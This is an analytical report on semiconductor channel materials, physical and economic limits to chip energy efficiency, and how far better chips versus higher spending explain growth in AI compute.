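The low temperature also makes these materials candidates for extra layers on top of a finished silicon chip, where larger contacts and slower transistors would be acceptable. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of the field, recommends concentrating on uses where the crystals have a real advantage instead of competing with silicon at what it does best. The next milestones it lists include a block of atom-thin logic above a silicon chip, and a pair of n-type and p-type transistors with gates shorter than 12 nanometres, equal on-currents and contact resistances within a factor of two.

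### China's WUJI processor and pilot line

Chinese researchers have another reason to pursue these materials. Export controls keep them from buying EUV lithography machines, and a naturally thin channel might give them better transistors without the most advanced equipment.

In April 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai presented WUJI, a 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors that can be made without EUV lithography. The previous record for this kind of material was 115 transistors, set in Vienna in 2017, according to Zhang's *World's first 1-nanometre RISC-V chip made in China with 2D materials*. The title's "1-nanometre" is the thickness of the material, not a manufacturing generation. Bao Wenzhong, one of WUJI's developers, compared working with such fragile sheets to carving tofu instead of jade.

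WUJI has about 40% as many transistors as the 2019 nanotube processor, and it is slow. *Chips in the Flatland* puts the clock speed of such processors in the kilohertz range, about 100,000 times slower than early silicon chips with similar transistor counts. That ratio looks too high, since Intel's 8080 of 1974 had roughly as many transistors and ran at 2 megahertz, about 2,000 times faster than a 1-kilohertz chip. Even the smaller gap means that WUJI shows what researchers can assemble but gives little indication of how fast the material could be.

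In February 2025 Bao founded Yuanjiwei, called Shanghai Atomic Technology in some English reports, to manufacture such chips. In July 2026 the company opened what it calls the world's first 8-inch (200-millimetre) pilot line for these semiconductors, according to TrendForce's *China's Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (2026). It also released version 0.1 of a 500-nanometre process design kit, the rules and transistor models that engineers need to design chips for a factory.

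The company aims to match 90-nanometre silicon by the end of 2026 and 5-nanometre silicon by 2029. Six months earlier, its targets were 28 nanometres in 2027 and 5 or even 3 nanometres in 2028 (Zhou, 2026, *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip*), so the 5-nanometre date has slipped by a year.

The new schedule is still very hard to believe. Silicon manufacturers took more than 25 years to get from 500 to 5 nanometres, over about 13 generations. Yuanjiwei would have to do it in about three and a half years, or one generation every three months. It can buy equipment that the pioneers of silicon had to invent, which should make the early steps much faster. But a process as dense as TSMC's 5-nanometre generation needs a gate pitch of about 51 nanometres. Imec, TSMC and ASML have just reached that spacing, but only in individual transistors made with EUV lithography.

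"Equivalent" could also mean something easier to achieve than equal density. For example, a company might count a chip with larger transistors as equivalent if it used as little power. TrendForce does not define the term, so the target will be hard to check even in 2029.

Yuanjiwei's plans for memory look more realistic. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge slowly leaks away through a transistor, so the chip has to keep rewriting it. Transistors with a wide band gap leak much less, which would save some of the energy used for rewriting. They also would not need to carry as much current as the transistors in fast logic. The company intends to bond its chips to silicon ones, which would do the demanding arithmetic.

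### The four materials compared

Chipmakers prefer these crystals to nanotubes and graphene mainly because they fit more easily into existing chip production. Electrons still move faster in nanotubes, and silicon is the only one of the four materials used in commercial logic chips.

| | Silicon | Carbon nanotubes | Graphene | Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap (eV) | 1.1 | About 0.6–0.9 in tubes suited to logic | None in a plain sheet | About 1.6–1.8 |
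| Channel thickness (nm) | 5–7, with a practical limit near 3 | About 1 | About 0.3 | About 0.7 |
| Speed of electrons | Moderate | High | High, but much lower in transistors that switch off | Low |
| Tunnelling in short channels | Moderate | High | Cannot switch off in any case | Low |
| Largest processor | Tens of billions of transistors or more | 14,702 transistors | None | 5,900 transistors |
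| Main obstacle in logic | Heat, contacts and wires | Purity, spacing and threshold drift | No band gap | Contact resistance and wafer-scale crystal |

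## How do forecasters estimate the limits of chip efficiency?

Forecasters either extend past trends until they reach a physical limit, or add up the least energy an operation could need. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has done both. In its energy model, the ceiling for conventional chips is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. Other researchers think the ceiling is only about ten times the H100's efficiency. Most of the disagreement is about how far engineers can lower the voltage and shorten the wires. A better switch would at most double the ceiling, unless it also allowed lower voltages or shorter wires.

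### Projecting transistors down to the size of an atom

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast the speed of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explain almost all the differences in speed. One is the number of cores, the small processors that a GPU contains by the thousand. The other is the process size, meaning the number in the node's name. The fitted formula is

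log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the cores makes a GPU about 89% faster, while halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it only 32% faster. Smaller transistors matter mainly because they make room for more cores.

Epoch then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Process size had been halving about every five years. The model stops this shrinking at a size drawn at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres and almost no chance of a value below 0.7. The 0.7-nanometre figure comes from the thinnest fin researchers had made by 2020, a single sheet of molybdenum disulfide.

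After that, a GPU can gain cores only by using fewer transistors for each one. The lowest ratio in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest among GPUs used for AI was about 2.4 million. Epoch expected the limit to lie between these figures. In the model, speed stops improving once GPUs reach that limit.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the top GPUs reached both limits between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ single-precision (32-bit) operations per second. At a process size of 1.5 nanometres, the formula gives 10¹⁴ for a GPU with about 23,000 cores and 10¹⁵ for one with about 280,000.

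### How the GPU forecast has aged

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went on sale in 2026, performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ single-precision operations per second, according to Nvidia. That is just inside the predicted range. Rubin consists of two chips, each about as large as lithography machines can print, so a single chip is still below the range.

AI developers rarely use ordinary single-precision arithmetic, however. The same GPU performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in TF32, a shortened version of single precision. It reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers, 35 times the top of Epoch's range. The difference comes from tensor cores, circuits built to multiply tables of numbers, which Epoch deliberately left out. The forecast may therefore be right about single-precision arithmetic but be of little use for predicting the speed of AI hardware.

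Epoch's use of process size has held up less well. Epoch knew that the number was not a real length, but found that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor. It is no longer safe to assume this. In Imec's roadmap, the sizes in the process names fall from 2 nanometres in 2025 to 0.7 in 2033, close to Epoch's trend, but the side of a square with the same area as the basic cell shrinks by only 27%. Imec has already named generations smaller than 0.7 nanometres. Transistors per square millimetre would have been a better measure.

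Epoch also left out three-dimensional designs, and manufacturers now expect to get most of their extra density from stacking. Each of these omissions makes the estimated ceiling too low. But the model also has no explicit limit on heat, so it overestimates how many cores a chip can run at once.

Epoch seems to make a mistake when it converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ operations per second for three years performs about 10²² operations, so the figure is only right if the GPU costs one dollar. At $10,000 per GPU, it would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

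### Adding up the energy of one operation

The GPU forecast concerns speed, but in a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, energy matters more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, therefore estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could use for one operation. Their model has two parts:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)

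The first part is the energy used by the transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues gave a range for each quantity. Each midpoint in this table is the geometric mean of the range, which is the square root of the product of its low and high ends.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
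| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 pF per metre | 63 pF per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The estimated number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. In a typical chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives the low end of 30. The high end allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that all of them switch. The H100's transistor count supports this allowance. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even a third of that number is about ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

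For wires, Ho and colleagues took today's capacitance as the high end and a tenth of it as the low end. They estimated that a wire is about five times as long as the distance between gates. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected this distance to be 38 nanometres in 2037, which gives a wire length of 190 nanometres. For the low end, they assumed transistors 2.5 nanometres wide.

The forecasters left out leakage because FinFETs had reduced it so much. They calculated that even if leakage per transistor did not improve at all, it would be 10 to 100 times smaller than the rest of the chip's energy use in a typical case.

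Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The results, averaged on a logarithmic scale, came to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. That gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

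The uncertainty, at one standard deviation, is a factor of five in either direction, which is roughly the range of 50 to 1,000 times that Ho and colleagues give in their summary. If the results are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the model gives about a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

### How much room is left in 2026?

Rubin is more efficient than the H100, but the gain is small at 16-bit precision. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that one Rubin GPU draws about 1,800 to 2,300 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. According to Nvidia, 100 megawatts can power a whole data centre with 40,000 GPUs, including the equipment that supports them.

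| Hardware | Operations per joule | Times below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 |
| Rubin GPU, 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130–170 |
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180 |
| Rubin GPU, 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240–310 |

These figures leave out sparsity, a feature that raises the advertised speed by counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

The H100 was not the best baseline even when it was new. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA accelerator at up to 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits, about the same as Rubin.

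Nvidia has concentrated on speeding up calculations with shorter numbers. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. Since power per GPU roughly doubled by Sharma's figures, 16-bit efficiency hardly changed and may have fallen. Gains from shortening numbers will run out, because numbers cannot get much shorter than 4 bits. The 4-bit row is therefore the better guide to how much efficiency chips can still gain from physical improvements.

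The room for improvement looks larger at 4 bits because real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the model assumes. Under the model, going from 16 to 4 bits makes a chip 16 times as efficient, but Rubin becomes only about 9 times as fast. The gain is smaller because the energy needed to move and store numbers falls only roughly in proportion to their length, and control circuits use the same amount of energy whatever the length.

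Operations per joule is also an incomplete measure of progress in AI hardware. Nvidia projects that a rack of Rubin GPUs will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation when running one large language model, far more than the gain in arithmetic. Faster memory and better links between chips keep the arithmetic units busy, so a chip could become much more useful without getting closer to the efficiency limit in Ho and colleagues' model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index, introduced in November 2026, that measures memory and communication as well as operations per second.

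### Would a better switch help?

The midpoints show how much of the ceiling depends on the transistor. Switching takes 300 × 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Charging the wires takes

63 × 10⁻¹² × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.24² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

Switching accounts for about half of the total energy, so a perfect switch that used none would only halve it. This is an inference from the ranges Ho and colleagues give. They do not make this calculation or discuss new channel materials.

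The next table repeats the calculation with less optimistic assumptions about the wires. The "roadmap" rows use today's wire capacitance, the 190-nanometre wire length and 0.6 volts, and keep the other values at their midpoints. Energies are in attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules).

| Case | Switches (aJ) | Wires (aJ) | Efficiency relative to the H100 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 52 | 55 | 420 times |
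| Midpoints, perfect switch | 0 | 55 | 800 times |
| Midpoints, half the voltage | 52 | 14 | 680 times |
| Roadmap wires and voltage | 52 | 4,100 | 11 times |
| Roadmap, perfect switch | 0 | 4,100 | 11 times |
| Roadmap, half the voltage | 52 | 1,030 | 41 times |

The first row gives 420 times, about twice the published 207. The published figure is lower because Ho and colleagues drew values at random, and one of the two parts often came out high. The larger part determines most of the total, so these draws raised the average energy.

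If wires and voltage improve only as far as the roadmap expects, a perfect switch makes almost no difference to efficiency, but halving the voltage makes the chip nearly four times as efficient. The table understates the benefit of a lower voltage, because the energy per switch is fixed in the model but also falls with the voltage in a real transistor.

A new channel material would therefore help mainly by letting chips run at a lower voltage or use shorter wires. Nanotubes are promising for lowering voltage, and atom-thin materials could shorten wires if manufacturers used them to build extra layers of transistors.

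Strictly speaking, Ho and colleagues' ceiling does not apply to such chips, because it covers only conventional processors, which they define as those without engineered nanomaterials, optical links, analogue arithmetic or computing inside memory. But the two-part formula applies to any transistor that charges wires, whatever its channel is made of.

### Ten times or two hundred?

Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories is much more pessimistic about conventional chips. He and Edwards estimate that these chips can become only about ten times more efficient. The 2022 roadmap projects a twofold improvement, and Frank and Edwards think another fourfold or so might be possible before thermal noise makes transistors unreliable.

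Frank and Edwards base their estimate on whole logic gates, counting the unwanted capacitance inside each cell and the wires and other gates that each gate has to drive. They calculate that a gate therefore uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as its transistors alone. Ho and colleagues allow for wires and transistors far smaller than any on the roadmap. With roadmap wires and voltage, their model gives a factor of 11, close to Frank and Edwards' ten. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because the groups expect different improvements in wires and voltage beyond current plans.

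The optimistic end of Ho and colleagues' ranges seems unlikely. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 200 picofarads per metre since at least 2007, and the roadmap projects no improvement. Replacing the insulation around the wires with a vacuum would reduce capacitance by a factor of about four, so a tenfold reduction would also require wider spacing between the wires. A transistor 2.5 nanometres wide seems even less likely, because contacts and spacers alone take up about 26 nanometres in Imec's designs for the 2040s.

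The low end of the voltage range is doubtful as well. At the ideal swing of 60 millivolts per decade, a supply of 0.1 volts allows an on-current at most 46 times the off-current, while logic needs a ratio of at least about 10,000. The midpoint of the range, 0.24 volts, just reaches that ratio. Ho and colleagues cite one study that found the lowest total energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that a circuit becomes so slow that leakage cancels the saving. They also cite an estimate that practical chips need 0.5 volts, 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

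A new channel material cannot remove the part of the supply voltage needed to control leakage, because the 60-millivolt limit applies to every ordinary transistor regardless of material. A channel that carries current more easily could reduce the other part, which is 0.3 volts. Halving it would lower the supply from 0.5 to 0.35 volts and cut the energy for charging wires by about half.

The number of switches per operation is another weak point, because both parts of the formula are proportional to it. If the high end were 30,000 instead of 3,000, the midpoint would rise and the ceiling would fall by a factor of about three. With ranges this wide, the central estimate depends heavily on the endpoints the researchers chose. They reply that earlier forecasts gave no ranges at all, so nobody could tell whether later chips had proved those forecasts wrong. They describe the model as a first attempt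 and publish the code so that others can change the inputs.

The paper also misstates the range of efficiency that wires allow. It gives 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, which is the result of using voltage (V) in the formula instead of V². The correct range is about 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The headline result seems unaffected. The simulation's average was 4.7 × 10¹⁵, and it must have used V² because V could not have given an average above 3.6 × 10¹⁵.

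A bigger omission is the energy needed to move data over longer distances, because Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. By their figures, sending one bit across a present-day chip takes about 600 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), and reading one from external memory takes about 5,000. At their efficiency ceiling, sending a 4-bit number across the chip would use the energy of 11,000 operations, and reading it from external memory would use the energy of 94,000. Lower voltages would reduce the energy needed to move data too, but a real chip could approach the ceiling only if it used each number many thousands of times. They intended the ceiling as an upper bound, and the real limit for AI is probably well below it.

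Some researchers put the floor much higher. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at about 100 femtojoules per operation and concludes that further progress needs new devices and materials. That floor cannot apply to all arithmetic, because Rubin already uses only 51 to 66 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. Rubin uses 450 to 575 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so a 100-femtojoule floor would still allow efficiency to improve about fivefold.

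A central estimate somewhat below a 200-fold gain in efficiency seems reasonable. Current plans for wires and voltage would allow a tenfold gain, and a 40-fold gain would need about half the roadmap's voltage. A 200-fold gain would need large improvements in several factors at once, some of which have not improved for nearly twenty years.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a much lower limit on the energy of computing. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

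E = kT × ln(2)

as heat. A memory cell could hold a 0 or a 1 before it is erased, but afterwards it can only hold a 0. The cell has fewer possible states than before, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the cell lost. At 300 kelvin the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a 0 is not enough to determine which inputs the gate received.

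No practical switch could run at this limit, because heat would constantly flip it. The chance of an error is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the barrier that holds the bit. Ho and colleagues' midpoint of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules is about 42 kT. In a chip with 100 billion transistors, a tenth of which switch a billion times a second, a barrier of that size would allow about seven errors per second. Keeping errors below one in ten years would take about 63 kT, only 1.5 times as much energy. At the low end of their range, one switching operation in 1,400 would fail. AI models tolerate some errors in their arithmetic, but errors at that rate would also affect the control circuits.

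Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) within the present paradigm, and by about six (a factor of a million) if chips approach Landauer's limit. The first figure is Ho and colleagues' result rounded down, so it adds no independent evidence.

For the second, Forethought counts the information that an operation destroys. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps, Forethought assumes 10 bit erasures per operation and gets about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, roughly three million times fewer.

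However, a normal multiplier erases many more than 10 bits, because each of its gates erases information. The table adds the energy for these extra erasures and for other practical overheads one at a time. It uses Ho and colleagues' midpoints, with four times as many switches and wires for 8-bit numbers as for 4-bit ones.

| What one 8-bit operation has to pay for | Operations per joule | Improvement over 10¹³ |
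|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at Landauer's limit | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 million times |
| 1,200 switches at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 29,000 times |
| 1,200 switches, each with a margin for reliability | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 480 times |
| The same switches and their wires | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 230 times |

Nearly all the difference between six orders of magnitude and two comes from the erasures inside the multiplier and the reliability margin, and a new channel material would not remove either. Chips could get close to six orders only if they avoided erasing intermediate results and recovered the energy stored in each switch. Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats limits on Landauer's scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

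### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information in its outputs to recover its inputs, so in principle it has no minimum energy per operation.

To save energy in practice, the circuit also has to charge its wires gently. In an ordinary chip, a transistor suddenly connects a wire to the full supply voltage, and the whole switching energy of C × V² ends up as heat. In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. If the rise takes a time t that is much longer than the circuit's natural charging time RC, the loss is about

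E ≈ C × V² × RC / t

Doubling the time halves the loss, though leakage sets a lower limit. The energy returns afterwards to the power supply, which has to produce a suitable rising and falling voltage with very little loss of its own. Frank's group has designed and patented a circuit for this, which worked well in simulations with a simple load.

Frank and Edwards calculate that adiabatic versions of ordinary silicon transistors could be up to about 400 times as efficient as conventional logic. This preliminary modelling result applies to chips that run very slowly and give off very little heat. At standard voltages, the largest gain was 21-fold, at a power of 0.18 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 86 watts per square centimetre for an H100.

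Spreading an H100's power that thinly would take about 480 chips of the same size. Together they would do about 21 times as much work for the same electricity, but each operation would need more than 20 times as much silicon. Reversible computing would therefore make sense only if transistors became very cheap, for example by stacking many layers of them. It would also need new circuit designs and design software. A channel material with less leakage would help, because leakage limits how slowly the circuits can usefully run, but a new material isn't required.

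### Physical and economic limits

The same trade-off applies to conventional chips. Veedrac's essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* points out that operators can save energy by buying more chips and running them at a lower clock speed, which allows a lower voltage. Whether this saves money depends on the cost of the chips compared with the cost of electricity.

In 2023, running AI chips more slowly to save energy would have cost more than it saved. Ho and colleagues give the price of an H100 as $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years as about $3,000, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If halving the chip's speed also halved the energy per operation, the same work would need two chips and half the electricity, so the total cost would rise from about $33,000 to about $61,500. Chip designers therefore have good reason to stop well short of the most efficient design that physics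 allows.

This could change if chips became ten times cheaper, because electricity would then make up half of the cost. It could also change for a company that cannot get a larger grid connection. Such a company may value efficiency far more than its electricity bill suggests, because efficiency is the only way to get more computation from that site. In either case, a physical ceiling does not show how close to it the industry will get, but it limits how cheap computing can become. If hardware were free and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² operations at Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling.

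### Hardware limits in the biological anchors forecast

Earlier forecasters handled hardware limits more simply. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential draft report on when companies might be able to afford the computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation that would take by comparison with biology, such as the human brain or the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

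The cap did not come from a physical model. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down the first 144-fold improvement, which Cotra thought possible in about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for AI, with shorter numbers and better communication | 6 |
| Development costs spread over a longer period | 2 |
| Chips that stay in use for longer | 2 |
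| Mass production and further specialisation | 2 |

Transistors contribute only a factor of three. More than half of the six orders of magnitude would still be missing after these 20 years. For the longer term, Cotra relied on unknown advances and technologies such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits and reversible computing. According to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra called the hardware figures the least robust in her report, especially after 2040.

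Cotra's cap is about 10²⁴ operations per dollar, roughly 100 times more than Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling allows at today's electricity prices. Even with 4-bit numbers and free hardware, the cap would be about six times too high. The full six orders of magnitude of improvement would therefore require much cheaper electricity or a way around the limits of conventional chips. The 16-bit ceiling allows an improvement of about 2,700 times over Cotra's updated starting point of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar in 2025.

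Hadshar reports that a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected slower progress, with computing prices halving every 4.1 years. Over 50 years, prices would fall by a factor of about 4,700, compared with a million at Cotra's rate. Much of the long-term difference came from disagreement about how likely new technologies were to make computing substantially cheaper. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast of the same kind, lets users set the hardware trend themselves.

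One critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra was close on how fast computation would become cheaper but greatly underestimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her median date of 2050 now looks too late for that reason. The hardware cap could not have affected the result so soon, because prices halving every 2.5 years would take about 50 years to reach it.

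## Could a new material arrive in time to sustain AI compute growth?

A new channel material would probably arrive too late, and help too little, to sustain the present growth of AI compute. Spending accounts for more than half of that growth, and most of the improvement in chips has come from better design, number formats with fewer bits, and larger packages. Earlier changes to the silicon transistor took about 8 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to volume production, and carbon nanotube transistors have not got there after 28 years. But spending cannot keep growing at its present rate into the late 2030s, so a new material could matter more by then. Tripling energy efficiency would equal only 14 months of compute growth at today's pace, but silicon may by then be improving so slowly that the same gain would equal about 15 years of its progress.

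### Better chips or more spending?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In its analysis of chip prices, Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Higher spending has to supply the rest:

2.5 = 1.49 × 1.68

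Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln(1.49) / ln(2.5) = 0.40 / 0.92 ≈ 0.44

Better performance per dollar therefore explains a little over two fifths of the growth, and spending explains the rest.

Chips account for a smaller share by other measures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues studied 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). They found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year, although they had no price for about a third of the chips.

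| Measure of performance per dollar | Growth per year | Share of growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|
| Average dollar spent since 2023 | 49% | 44% |
| The same, 90% confidence interval | 36–66% | 34–55% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 41% | 37% |
| Successive chips since the early 2010s | 32% | 30% |

The 49% and the 2.5-fold growth also cover slightly different periods, but Epoch's quarterly sales figures let us compare spending and performance per dollar over the same period. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so better chips account for almost half of the growth. If the comparison starts a year earlier, when companies were rushing to buy H100s, their share falls to a quarter. Two fifths is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true share varies a lot from year to year.

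Better chips account for less of the growth in the largest training runs. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. On the same logarithmic scale, spending explains 78% of the growth in compute. Companies have also trained for longer and used more chips for each model.

Electricity use shows a similar pattern. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the energy efficiency of leading chips was improving by 40% a year, which means doubling every two years. Its November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year. At either rate, the power that newly sold chips need has been growing 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according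 to Epoch AI. Additional electricity therefore accounts for almost 80% of that growth in capacity.

### How much of the improvement comes from transistors?

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a presentation to the US National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2024) attributed a 5,000-fold increase in the speed of a single Nvidia chip between 2012 and 2024 to five sources. The last column gives each source's share of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

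| Source | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

Complex instructions save energy because fetching and decoding an instruction takes about the same energy however complex it is. In Dally's example, this overhead is 30 picojoules. That is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-add, but 22% of the energy of a tensor-core instruction, which multiplies small tables of numbers.

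A threefold gain from manufacturing over 12 years is 9.6% a year, which would explain about a tenth of the growth in compute sold. That share is probably too low, since smaller transistors also made room for the tensor cores. TSMC forecasts that its A12 process will be 2.3 times as efficient as N3P, which implies a gain of 23% a year between 2025 and 2029, or a quarter of the growth. Transistors probably contribute between a tenth and a quarter of the growth in compute.

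The latest large gain in AI chip speed needed almost no progress in transistors. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, both use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology. By Dally's figures, the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of that gain comes from using twice as much silicon. The B200 consists of two chips, each as large as lithography machines can print and only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100.

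In Epoch's data, the version of this chip sold as the GB200 nevertheless offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. Since the chip is 2.5 times as fast, this implies a price about 1.4 times as high. Customers got twice the silicon for that price, so part of the improvement in value reflects Nvidia's pricing.

Number formats play a smaller part in the recent figures than in Dally's. Epoch multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so a chip's figure doesn't rise if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But Epoch's figures still include some of the gain from shorter numbers, because Nvidia's newer GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits. For the B300, a GPU of the same generation, Del Sozzo and colleagues list 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. That is 3.1 times as many, and Epoch's method cancels out only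 a doubling.

Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed, since it puts the GB300 at about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016. Multiplying operations by bits gives a ratio of 184 at 4 bits and 118 at 8 bits. With the 8-bit speed, performance per dollar would have risen about 2.05-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, rather than the published 2.5-fold, so faster 4-bit arithmetic may account for almost a quarter of the improvement. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts the compute sold in 8-bit operations. Using 8-bit speeds throughout, better chips account for closer to a third of the growth than two fifths.

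These gains will be hard to repeat. Epoch sees little or no room below 4 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further shortening implausible. Dally is more hopeful, and said in a lecture reported by NUS (2026) that there was still room to improve on today's 4-bit systems. But the 8-fold reduction from 32 bits to 4 cannot happen again, because a second one would leave half a bit per number.

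At a fixed 16-bit precision, efficiency gains have already slowed. By the earlier estimates, Nvidia's Rubin GPU performs 1.2 to 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which came four years before it. That is an improvement of only 5–12% a year.

### When memory holds the chip back

Faster transistors help only with the part of a task that depends on them. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much of the improvement in AI chips comes from manufacturing alone. It divides the running time into work limited by arithmetic (c), by memory bandwidth (bw) and by delays (l):

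speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each r is a share of the original time, and each s is how many times faster that part becomes. For language models, the article uses shares of 64% for arithmetic, 26% for bandwidth and 10% for delays. Moving from 12- to 3-nanometre technology could make arithmetic 14.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth would not change, because it depends on separate memory chips. If delays improve 2.6-fold, the total is

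1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

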